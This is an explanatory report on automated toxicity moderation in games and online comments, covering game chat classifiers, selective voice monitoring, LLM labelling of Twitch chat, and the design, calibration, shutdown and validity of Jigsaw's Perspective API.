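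About 80 percent of the chat in the two games was in English, and Ubisoft lacked labelled game chat in other languages. Yang and colleagues therefore collected 15 existing datasets, mostly from social media, in French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, and simplified and traditional Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to relabel every entry with Ubisoft's categories, and kept only the entries where the model and the original human annotators agreed on whether the text was toxic. This saved a great deal of human labour, but it discarded between 10 and 69 percent of each dataset, including the ambiguous cases from which a classifier could learn the most. The researchers had planned for moderators to review the discarded entries, but this had not been done.

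Results on real game chat varied widely by language. Depending on the game, the equally weighted F1 score was 57 to 59 percent for German, 36 to 45 percent for French, 33 to 48 percent for Portuguese and 39 to 45 percent for Russian. It was 19 percent for Japanese, although most of the sampled Japanese text was machine-translated or deliberately garbled. One person per language judged 450 lines from each game, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

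At Ubisoft, the model identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a penalty. That is a tiny share of a popular game's players, far below the 29 percent of Siege players ToxBuster flagged in the 2023 test. Ubisoft evidently acts on only a small fraction of what such a model could flag. The figure doesn't measure how many offenders the system misses.

### How software moderates voice chat

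Voice moderation starts with choosing which audio to process, since analysing every conversation in a large game is expensive. Software then converts the selected speech to text, measures features of the sound, or both. A classifier uses the results to classify each clip as harmful or not and to identify the kind of harm. The system then passes the clip to a moderator or applies a penalty.

Call of Duty uses ToxMod, made by the startup Modulate. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) reports that ToxMod analyses emotion and volume as well as the words and the apparent intention behind them. Machine-learning models then assign each clip to a main type of harm. The sound can show what a transcript loses, such as whether "nice shot" was praise or a sneer. Analysing speech also adds a source of error,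 because a misheard word can turn a harmless sentence into an insult.

Activision began testing ToxMod in North America on 30 August 2023, in Modern Warfare II and Warzone. It extended the system to most of the world, excluding the Asia-Pacific region, when Modern Warfare III came out on 10 November. ToxMod handled only English at that time. Activision has since reported a fall in harmful voice chat.

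### Choosing whom to monitor

Morrier and colleagues studied the first step, choosing the audio. They used 207 million records from the month after Modern Warfare III's release, each covering one player in one match. ToxMod had flagged toxic speech in 0.037 percent of them, or about one in 2,700. At that rate, an operator who picks matches at random will spend nearly all of the budget on harmless conversation or silence.

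In one model of monitoring, listening to a player for one match costs *c* and catching toxic speech earns a reward of 1, so monitoring is worthwhile only if the chance of toxic speech is greater than *c*. When a game is new, the operator doesn't know these chances and has to learn them by monitoring some players who seem unlikely to offend. This wastes money at first but improves later choices.

Their method, an existing algorithm called LinUCB, makes this trade-off explicit. It monitors a player if

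*p* + *δs* > *c*,

where *p* is the estimated chance of toxic speech, *s* is the uncertainty of that estimate, and *δ* sets how much the operator values exploration. Suppose that *c* is 0.0005, *δ* is 2, and a certain kind of player has an estimated chance of 0.0004 with an uncertainty of 0.0001. The left side is 0.0006, so the system listens. If further data leaves the estimate unchanged but cuts the uncertainty to 0.00002, the left side falls to 0.00044 and the system stops listening to such players. The algorithm updates its estimates once a day.

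It calculates *p* from eight facts known before the match. They cover the player's skill, how it compares with that of teammates and opponents, whether friends are on the same team and what share of the team they make up, how many matches the player has played in the session, and recent reports by and against the player. Morrier and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that monitors players at random and keeps monitoring anyone it catches once.

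| Share of player-matches monitored | Toxic cases found, simpler method | Toxic cases found, LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 20% | 36% | 55% |
| 30% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 66% | 85% |

The gain was largest at 30 percent, where the new method found about 50 percent more cases for the same amount of monitoring. Even there, the system would have had to monitor about 1,100 player-matches for each toxic one. The experiment was a simulation on past data and used ToxMod's flags as the truth, so abuse that ToxMod failed to recognise didn't count as missed.

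Toxicity probably depends on both habit and circumstances. Morrier and colleagues conclude that it depends on circumstances and isn't just the habit of a few bad players, but the evidence is mixed. Their method's inputs included reports against the player from the previous 24 hours, which partly reflect past behaviour. Players with friends on their team were more likely to produce toxic speech, but friends may talk more, and the data were counts of flagged matches, not adjusted for how much anyone said. Schurger-Foy and colleagues found that a player's messages in other matches helped predict whether a new message was toxic.

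Selective monitoring also affects who gets caught. If the system mainly monitors groups of friends, it will mainly find offenders among them, while equally abusive solo players go unnoticed. The operator can reduce this problem by continuing to monitor some players whom the model rates as low-risk.

### Language models and Twitch chat

ToxBuster is a small model trained on many labelled examples. A large language model can instead classify messages from written instructions alone (zero-shot classification). In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used this method on 20.2 million messages from 4,452 broadcasts on Twitch, a platform where people watch others play. The messages came from viewers, not players. The researchers gave Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, each message with the preceding ten seconds of chat. The model classified the message as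 toxic or not by Twitch's own definitions and assigned a category to each toxic message.

The model labelled 2.4 percent of messages toxic. The rate was 3.2 percent for team battle games such as League of Legends, 2.1 percent for multiplayer shooters and 2.0 percent for sports games. Rates for individual games ranged from 0.7 percent for Minecraft to 4.0 percent for Red Dead Redemption 2. Harassment was the main category in about three-quarters of toxic messages, often with swearing.

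To check the labels, three game researchers judged 100 messages, half of which were toxic. Their agreement with the model averaged 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, and their agreement with one another was 0.55. Fuchs and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But that is only moderate agreement, and the sample is weak evidence for the overall rate of 2.4 percent. If one in 40 of the messages the model called harmless were actually toxic, the true rate would be about twice as high, and a check of some 50 such messages could easily fail to reveal that.

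Differences between games are also hard to interpret. Fuchs and colleagues could collect only messages that Twitch's filters and the streamers' moderators had left in place, so a game's low toxicity rate may reflect strict moderation rather than polite viewers. Aggression was the main category for 34 percent of toxic messages in single-player shooters, compared with 12 percent in multiplayer shooters. Some viewers of the single-player games may have been urging the streamer to kill a fictional character. Phi-4 had access to the chat but not the game, so it couldn't always have identified such cases.

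Cost has been one of the main arguments against using large models for live moderation, and it is partly why Yang and colleagues preferred small ones in 2025. The Twitch study suggests that the difference in cost is shrinking. It used four graphics cards to label the chat from about 29,000 hours of broadcasts in 306 hours, roughly 95 times faster than the chat had appeared. A large game would need many more cards, but a company could already afford to send a large model the lines that a small one classifies with low confidence.

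### Company practice in 2026

Companies combine automatic detection with player reports and human review. In the online shooter Wildgate, moderation tools scan voice chat, text and display names for hate speech and sexually explicit language. Dreamhaven's *Penalties and Appeals in Wildgate* says the tools can act without a report. Player reports go to a queue for human moderators. Dreamhaven's *How to Report Players & the Penalty System* lists escalating penalties: a warning, a mute of up to an hour, a mute of 1 to 30 days, and suspension from the game. Players can appeal penalties.

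Epic Games, the publisher of Fortnite, also bases its penalties on how serious the offence is and how many sanctions the player already has. Players can follow the progress of their reports and appeal against sanctions. This gives them some of the information that League of Legends players said they lost when Riot replaced the Tribunal.

Marvel Rivals, a team shooter from the Chinese company NetEase, added automatic screening of voice chat in 2025. The game's *Community Management Upgrade Announcement* (2025) explains that inappropriate content had appeared more often in voice than in text. People oversee the screening, which supplements player reports and manual review.

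Reporting still mattered after that. In September 2026 a faulty update removed "Hate Speech" from the list of reasons for reporting a player. According to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals' creative director addresses hate speech controversy*, slurs and hate speech then rose sharply. If so, automatic screening alone wasn't enough to deter people who thought others could no longer report them.

On 15 October 2026 NetEase announced "significantly harsher penalties" for severe or repeated abuse in Marvel Rivals' text and voice chat (DeFelice, 2026, *Marvel Rivals Toughens Penalties for Toxic Chat*). Each penalty depends on the nature of the offence, its severity and the player's record. NetEase also published a page explaining its rules on speech. A month earlier it had announced stricter penalties for inactivity, deliberately losing and leaving matches early (Marvel Rivals, 2026, *Stricter Penalties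 for Inactivity, Throwing, and Leaving Matches Early*), so it treats abusive speech and disruptive play as separate problems.

Harsher penalties make each false positive more harmful. Kicevski (2026), in *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation*, reports that some players want human review because the system can flag swearing meant as a compliment. Kicevski notes that these individual accounts don't show how often the system makes such mistakes.

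## How did Perspective turn a comment into a number?

Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, but the idea came partly from games. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the games world. They add that Riot's reported success with automatic warnings in League of Legends encouraged the developers. Jigsaw reasoned that abuse drives people out of discussions and that moderators can't read every comment, so software should learn to make judgements similar to theirs. To train it, Jigsaw needed many comments that people had already judged, and Wikipedia was a good source.

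### The Wikipedia study

Wikipedia's articles and users have talk pages, where editors discuss changes and sometimes insult each other. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) measures how common personal attacks are on these pages. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw. They collected 63 million comments posted from 2004 to 2015 by comparing successive versions of each page, which also recovered attacks that someone had later deleted.

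The researchers first took a random sample of 37,611 comments. Only 0.9 percent were attacks, or about 340 comments, which is very few to train a classifier on. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9 percent were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7 percent of the combined data, 13 times their share of the random sample.

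Workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower then labelled the comments. The researchers tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten of them judged each comment. Agreement was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about the 4,053 workers, and acknowledge that Wikipedia's own editors might have disagreed with them about what counts as an attack.

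The classifier was simple. It learned how strongly each short sequence of characters indicated an attack, then scored a comment by the sequences it contained. Character sequences worked better than whole words, probably because they still partly match when a word is spelled oddly. For example, "idiot" and "idiiot" are different words, but both contain "idi" and "iot". The classifier did not use the rest of the conversation or the author's history.

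The ten people who rated a comment often disagreed, so the researchers tried two ways of combining their answers. They trained models either on the majority's answer or on the fraction of people who saw an attack, so that 7 votes out of 10 became 0.7. Training on the fractions worked better even for predicting the majority's answer, and raised the AUC of the best type of model from 0.959 to 0.966. A comment that everyone considers an attack is probably different from one that divides people, but both can get the same majority label.

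To compare the model with people, Wulczyn and colleagues had 8,000 comments labelled 20 times each. They treated ten of each comment's labels as the truth and used the others to test how well a smaller group of people could predict it. The table also gives the rank correlation, which measures how well each set of predictions ranked the comments by how many people saw an attack.

| Predictor | AUC | Rank correlation |
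|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 people | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| 5 people | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| 10 people | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Model | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The model scored higher than groups of three people on both measures and matched groups of five on AUC. The comparison slightly favours the model, because three people voting yes or no can produce only four scores, which leaves many comments tied. The model was also predicting what other Crowdflower workers would say, so any bias the workers shared counted in its favour.

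For their analysis of Wikipedia, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.425, at which false positives and false negatives were equally common in the random sample. Precision and recall were both 0.63, so more than a third of the flags were wrong despite the high AUC. The two kinds of error cancel out in an estimate of the total number of attacks, but the flags would be a poor basis for blocking individual editors. The analysis suggested that almost 80 percent of attacks in 2015 came from people who made fewer than five that year. Fewer than a fifth of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week.

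### Toxicity and the other attributes

Perspective's first model came out of this work. According to *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), Jigsaw trained it on 100,000 comments with ten annotations each. The target changed from personal attacks to toxicity, which is broader because a comment can be toxic without attacking anyone in particular. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation.

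According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment for the toxicity model on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers didn't see the conversation the comment came from, and their instructions didn't quite match the published definition of toxicity. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the comment was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity.

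Jigsaw used these answers to build further scores, called attributes. Besides toxicity, the main ones were insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and severe toxicity. Identity attack covered hostility towards people because of, for example, their religion or sexuality. Severe toxicity came from the same ratings as toxicity but concentrated on comments that people found very toxic. The separate scores let a site treat different kinds of language differently. For example, "Damn, what a good article" should score higher for profanity than for insult, and a site that allows swearing could ignore the profanity score.

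A second group of attributes came from the New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had handled since 2007. These attributes included attacks on the author, attacks on another commenter, spam, incoherence and lack of substance. One called "likely to reject" estimated whether a Times moderator would have rejected the comment. Rieder and Skop found that other news outlets used it to encourage high-quality discussion, which meant adopting the Times's standards. The labels were less precise than they looked. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the Times, told Rieder and Skop that moderators had rejected most comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and would have used finer categories if they had known that the tags would be used to train a model. Jigsaw later added the experimental bridging attributes, for qualities such as reasoning and compassion.

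### From ten raters to one score

If six out of ten raters mark the comment "Only a fool would believe this article" as toxic, its training target is 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study by Perspective's team, also trains its models on the fraction of raters who call a comment toxic.

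During training, the model guesses a score *s* for the comment, and a formula called cross-entropy measures how far the guess is from the target *t*:

loss = −[*t* ln *s* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *s*)].

With a target of 0.6, a guess of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.98, while a guess of 0.6 gives the lowest possible loss, about 0.67. Training therefore pushes the model's score towards 0.6. If the target were the majority's answer, *t* would be 1, and training would push the score towards 1, as though all ten raters had agreed.

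The model can't fit every comment perfectly, because it has to use the same internal settings for all of them. It learns which patterns tend to go with high or low targets. When someone later writes "Only an idiot would believe this", which no rater has seen, the model might return 0.72. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would treat the comment as toxic, while a site with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through.

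Perspective returned a score and left the site to decide what to do with the comment. In an example from Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a program sends a comment and gets back a toxicity score of 0.9. The reply doesn't show which words raised the score.

### From words to characters

The early production models took words as their input. Rieder and Skop report that these models used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes the toxicity model of that time as a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text, and reports an AUC of 0.97. Jigsaw trained a separate model for each language, so comments that mixed languages caused problems. Deliberate misspellings are also hard for any model that depends on a fixed list of words.

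*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement model that handles many languages and has no fixed vocabulary. It reads bytes, the small units in which computers store text. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends the blocks in proportion to their scores. This lets it learn which groups of characters to treat as a unit. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then processes the result.

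Jigsaw first trained this model to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of the text came from web pages in many languages, and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Sites had sent some of these to Perspective for scoring, and Perspective kept the comments it scored unless the site opted out. Jigsaw then trained the model on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English.

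Lees and colleagues tested the new model on comments from Perspective's traffic, including translations. Its AUC averaged 0.919 across twelve languages, compared with 0.840 for a version of BERT that Jigsaw had adapted to online comments. In English, BERT was slightly better, with 0.982 against 0.977, so the gain was mainly in other languages. On comments that mixed languages, the new model scored 0.90 and the existing Perspective service 0.72, though Perspective didn't support all the languages. The researchers also disguised up to half the letters in English comments, for example by writing "4" for "a". Every model got worse, but a smaller version of the new one handled the disguised comments best.

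The new model went live on 9 December 2021, but only for ten languages that Perspective hadn't supported before. English and the other existing languages kept their older models, and Jigsaw planned to move them to the new one later. Perspective eventually covered 18 languages.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, says that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means 8 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. The score therefore estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how much harm it does. A mild insult that all ten raters call toxic gets a training target of 1, while a veiled threat that only four of them notice gets 0.4, even though it may be far more serious. Even the severe toxicity score estimates how likely a comment is to belong to the severe category. A site that gives longer bans for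 higher scores would often give the longest ones for the most obvious rudeness instead of the worst abuse.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) identify another problem with the "8 out of 10" explanation in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They describe the scores as uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* treats the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had adjusted them with isotonic regression, which maps a model's raw outputs to the frequencies observed in a dataset while keeping the outputs in the same order. Both accounts could be right if Jigsaw made the adjustment on the balanced dataset. The scores would then be accurate probabilities for that dataset but wrong for almost any real forum.

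Suppose that 90 percent of the comments that score 0.9 in the balanced data are toxic. Half of all comments in that data are toxic, so the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 1 before we see its score and 9 to 1 after. The score has multiplied the odds by 9. On a forum where 1 percent of comments are toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A comment that scores 0.9 there has a 1 in 12 chance of being toxic, or about 8 percent.

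For any score *s* and base rate *b*, the corrected probability is

*p* = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

| Score on balanced data | Probability if 10% of comments are toxic | Probability if 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that toxic comments and harmless comments each look the same in both places, and that only the proportion of toxic comments differs. It also applies only to comments with exactly the score shown. Comments above a threshold of 0.9 include some with higher scores, so more than 8 percent of them would be toxic.

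People have also rated comments as toxic less often than the scores would suggest. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) grouped comments by Perspective score and compared the scores with people's ratings. Comments with higher scores were more often rated toxic, but even the highest-scoring group had about as many benign comments as toxic ones. The base rate of toxic comments may explain part of this, and the participants may have been more tolerant than Jigsaw's raters.

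A site can avoid most of the problem by labelling a random sample of its own comments and choosing the threshold that works best on them. Wulczyn and colleagues chose theirs this way, and *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* tuned Perspective's threshold on tweets that people had labelled. Sites that only rank comments don't need the correction, because it leaves the order unchanged.

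### How publishers used the scores

Jigsaw intended Perspective to help moderators review comments, give feedback to the people writing them, and let readers filter what they saw. It advised against leaving moderation to the software because "the models make too many errors", according to the project's early website, Conversation AI.

The New York Times used the scores to help its moderators. In June 2017 it announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw and the Times developed a program called Moderator, in which staff use sliders to select all the comments within a range of scores and handle them together. They might approve many low-scoring comments at once and read the high-scoring ones individually. One person told Rieder and Skop that this "really lightens up the mental load" of never knowing when something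 awful will appear.

Coral, a commenting system whose customers included the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, used Perspective to warn authors as well. If a comment scored above the default threshold of 0.8, Coral told the author that it might be toxic and offered a chance to change it. Coral published the new version if it scored below the threshold, and otherwise held it for a moderator, who could see the score, to decide. On a site where 1 percent of comments are toxic, a comment that scores exactly 0.8 has only about a 4 percent chance of being toxic by the formula above, so it was sensible to give authors a second chance and have a person check. The Spanish newspaper El País also warned authors before they posted, and a plugin for the forum software Discourse both warned authors and alerted moderators.

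Tune, an experimental Chrome extension, let readers filter comments on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Disqus by turning a dial to set how much toxicity they were willing to see. It hid comments only from the person using it, so a mistake did not silence the author for everyone else, but other people could still see abusive comments.

By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. The number of comments was probably smaller, because one comment could lead to several requests. For instance, Jigsaw's *Research* page lists code that gives people feedback as they type, and a Coral user who revised a comment would have it scored twice. Little of this traffic went to the new multilingual model at first. Lees and colleagues report about 15 requests a second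 for its ten languages, or 1.3 million a day. Perspective was free, which made it attractive to researchers and AI developers with large amounts of text to score.

### Why Jigsaw is closing the service

Jigsaw announced the closure in an email to users, which qixils posted on GitHub on 8 January in *Add Perspective API* (2026). In the email, Jigsaw says that thousands of partners had used Perspective. It says it is ending the service because advances in AI have left "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area" and because its mission has moved on to new challenges.

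The first reason is plausible, since a general language model can now classify comments from written instructions, as Phi-4 did in the Twitch study. But Jigsaw published no usage figures with the announcement, so it's hard to tell how far demand had fallen and how much the decision reflected a change in Jigsaw's priorities. In 2021, Rieder and Skop had asked what would happen to the sites that relied on Perspective if Google decided to stop.

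According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw considered requests for access to Perspective or for higher usage limits until February 2026, and the service stays active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw isn't offering direct help with migration, though it mentions that other tools inspired by Perspective are available. Sites that switch will need to retest their thresholds, because a threshold of 0.8 may select quite different comments with another classifier.

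## Do toxicity scores measure toxicity?

Perspective was good at predicting how its raters would judge a comment. Whether those judgments measured toxicity is a question of construct validity. A construct is the explicitly defined quality that a measurement is meant to capture, and a measurement is valid if its results reflect that quality. For example, a maths exam full of long word problems can rank pupils the same way every year even if it mainly measures how well they read.

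A high AUC doesn't establish that a toxicity score measures toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity test sets were usually labeled under the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good results on such a test show that the model learned the scheme, but the scheme could still be a poor guide to toxicity, either because its definition is wrong or because the labels don't follow that definition.

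### The definition and the labels

Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. The instructions for the crowd workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Under these instructions, a comment had to meet only one of the two conditions, and it had to be only "somewhat likely" to make someone leave.

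Suppose someone writes "that referee is a bloody idiot" on a fan forum where everyone agrees. The comment is rude, but nobody will leave over it, so it is toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. A polite but graphic description of an infected wound on a cooking forum might drive readers away without being rude, so it would also be toxic only under the instructions.

Jigsaw's wording also varied. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version from one of Jigsaw's public machine-learning competitions that keeps both conditions. The practical effect of the wording is uncertain, because raters who had read a short definition and a few examples may have relied mostly on their own sense of rudeness.

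A larger problem is that nobody observed whether the comments made anyone leave the discussion. Paid raters read isolated comments from discussions they had no part in and guessed how other people would react. To find out whether comments rated toxic drive people away, researchers have to observe how readers behave.

### Do toxic comments make people leave?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 742 social media users, most recruited through advertisements on Twitter. The participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them, chosen at random, without telling them. It scored most text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data that Jigsaw had published, and hid anything that scored above 0.3.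 This removed about 7 percent of what the platforms would have shown and lowered the average toxicity score by 73 percent.

Participants who no longer saw toxic comments spent less time on the platforms, the opposite of what we would expect if such comments drove people away.

| Where | Change in minutes per day | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 | −9% |
| YouTube | −0.6 | −7% |
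| Twitter | −0.4 (not statistically significant) | −1% |
| 38 other sites | +1.8 | +22% |

Time spent on the three platforms together fell by about 2.3 minutes a day, and time on the other sites rose by 1.8. So most of the lost time seems to have gone to sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that curiosity is part of the reason. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But they found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read further posts like it. They found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version. The hateful and profane posts both counted as toxic, so a single toxicity score covers text that people like and text that they look at despite disliking it.

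Hartmann and colleagues cite the field experiment as evidence against Jigsaw's definition. They also cite *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, which found that toxic conversations get more replies and branch more widely. However, a heated topic could cause both the toxicity and the replies. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

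The experiment is good evidence that high-scoring comments don't drive away the average reader. It is much weaker evidence about targets of harassment, the people Jigsaw originally had in mind. Most of the hidden comments were probably aimed at someone other than the participant, and a small number of people leaving for good would hardly change an average. People whom abuse had already driven off Twitter were also unlikely to see an advertisement there. And someone can leave a discussion without leaving the platform, and spend the next half hour reading other arguments.

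The researchers also had to use a classifier to decide what to hide. Its training labels may have missed the comments that make people leave and included many that are merely rude. If so, the scores could be a poor measure of toxicity even if the definition is sound.

### What the raters couldn't see

Perspective scored each comment by itself, and its raters had read comments the same way. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested how much difference the missing context makes. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. Three people in each group judged each comment.

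| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic without context | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic without context | 9 | 230 |

The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. Pavlopoulos and colleagues call this a small but significant subset, though it is large compared with the number of toxic comments. If the labels given with context are correct, the raters without context found only 7 of the 16 toxic comments, a recall of 44 percent, and only 7 of the 11 comments they labeled toxic were toxic, a precision of 64 percent. A model that reproduced their labels perfectly would make the same mistakes.

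In one of the four comments that looked toxic only without context, an editor asks whether "flaming" is meant as an insult to gay people or a call to burn them. The previous comment discusses how people might misinterpret a flame on a gay pride emblem. Context can also make a comment look worse. "Great argument!" is a compliment by itself, but in one of the researchers' examples it follows a comment that praises someone's arguments and calls another editor "inherently stupid".

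The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat. Two groups of three people would disagree about a few comments even if they had seen the same material. The raters with context also had to say whether the previous comment was more or less toxic, which may have made them look harder for toxicity. But the direction of the effect seems real. In a larger sample of 20,000 comments, raters called 1.5 percent toxic with context and 0.6 percent without. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* also found that people judged more comments toxic when they could see the context.

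To give Perspective context, Pavlopoulos and colleagues sent it the previous comment along with the one to be scored. Its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each test included only about 30 toxic comments, and few of those would have depended on context. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found that classifiers made larger errors on comments whose perceived toxicity depended more on context, and recommended training on more such comments. Game chat should contain many of these, since most of the toxic Call of Duty messages that Schurger-Foy and colleagues labelled were toxic only in context.

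Missing context helps explain why Perspective misclassified counterspeech, meaning replies that object to abuse. People who object to an insult often repeat it, as in "calling her a stupid cow because she disagreed is disgusting". If "stupid cow" appears mostly in insults in a model's training data, the model will tend to score the objection as an insult too.

Banter between friends is even harder to classify. "You absolute donkey" may be affectionate from someone who has played with you for years and abusive from a stranger who has just lost. The previous message may not show whether the two players are friends. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective use information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. They admit that this would mean collecting more personal data, often about the people most at risk from its misuse.

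Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, an undocumented limit. A comment with four polite sentences before an insult could therefore have received a low score.

### Whose standard should count?

Even people who see the whole conversation disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The paper found about as many benign comments as toxic ones among those that Perspective scored highest. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, so a single score can't match everyone's judgement.

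Experience with games can also change what players count as toxic. *Don't You Know That You're Toxic* (Beres et al., 2021) found that players come to treat toxicity as a normal part of online play. Some don't report abuse because they see it as banter or as typical of games. A classifier trained on their reports or labels will learn to give such abuse low toxicity scores.

Suppose 90% of newcomers think that "uninstall the game, you're worthless" is toxic, but only 30% of veterans do. The training target is 0.9 if newcomers label the message and 0.3 if veterans do. Hiring more veterans would give a more precise estimate of what veterans think, but it would not make 0.3 a more accurate measure of toxicity.

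Jigsaw's definition could be applied by asking which messages make players leave, but the labels would come only from players who stayed, and they are the ones who could put up with the abuse. The Tribunal in League of Legends had a similar problem, since only players who had reached level 20 could judge cases.

The right standard therefore depends on what the classifier is for. A studio that wants to keep newcomers should give newcomers' judgement a lot of weight, even if veterans find the result oversensitive. A private server for old friends can reasonably use the friends' own standard. Perspective gave every site the same score for the same text, so a site could set a stricter or looser threshold but couldn't choose whose judgement the score reflected.

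### What averaging hides

Perspective's training targets combined the raters' answers into one number. As Wulczyn and colleagues had found, training on the fraction of raters who gave each answer works better than training on the majority's answer, because the fraction keeps some information about how much raters disagree, though not about who disagrees.

Suppose two comments each get a target of 0.5. The first is so ambiguous that every rater hesitates, and half of them happen to call it toxic. The second uses a phrase that one group recognises as an insult and another group has never heard. All five raters from the group that knows the phrase call the comment toxic, and all five from the other group call it harmless. More context might settle the first case. In the second, the raters who recognise the insult probably know something that the others don't. If only one rater in ten had come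 from the group that knows the phrase, the target would have been 0.1, and the comment would have fallen below any ordinary threshold.

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which a model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a comment, based on the text, the rater's characteristics and the rater's other labels. The operator then chooses the make-up of a jury. For a message about women players, the jury might have twelve people, six of them women. The system draws raters who fit that make-up from the data, predicts each one's label and combines the labels into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries so that the result doesn't depend on one draw.

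The verdict still combines different opinions, but the operator has to decide openly whose opinions count and can see when a different jury would change the result. This requires information about the raters, which Jigsaw did not publish for Perspective's main training data. It also requires enough labels from each group. Without them, the model will base its predictions on crude generalisations about how groups such as women or older players think.

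Individual judgements can be useful even with only a few raters per post. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 posts from one of Jigsaw's competitions and kept each rater's answer. They found that five answers per post were enough to show meaningful patterns of disagreement and to help separate real disagreement from careless labelling. Jigsaw typically collected at least ten answers for each. It also published the individual answers for 100,000 Wikipedia comments, though those answers were about personal attacks, not toxicity in general.

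### Sorting comments and measuring incivility

The weaknesses of toxicity scores matter more when researchers use the scores to measure something other than toxicity. Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier would get that score if, for example, only a quarter of the tweets it flagged were uncivil (25 percent precision) and it caught half of all the uncivil tweets (50 percent recall).

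F1 also depends on the base rate, so a low value doesn't prove that a tool measures the wrong thing. The imaginary classifier that caught 80 of 100 toxic messages among 10,000 and wrongly flagged 200 others has an F1 of 0.42. But 0.33 is still poor. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would get the same score. One plausible explanation is that politicians can be uncivil without being rude, for instance by using formal language to accuse an opponent of betraying the country.

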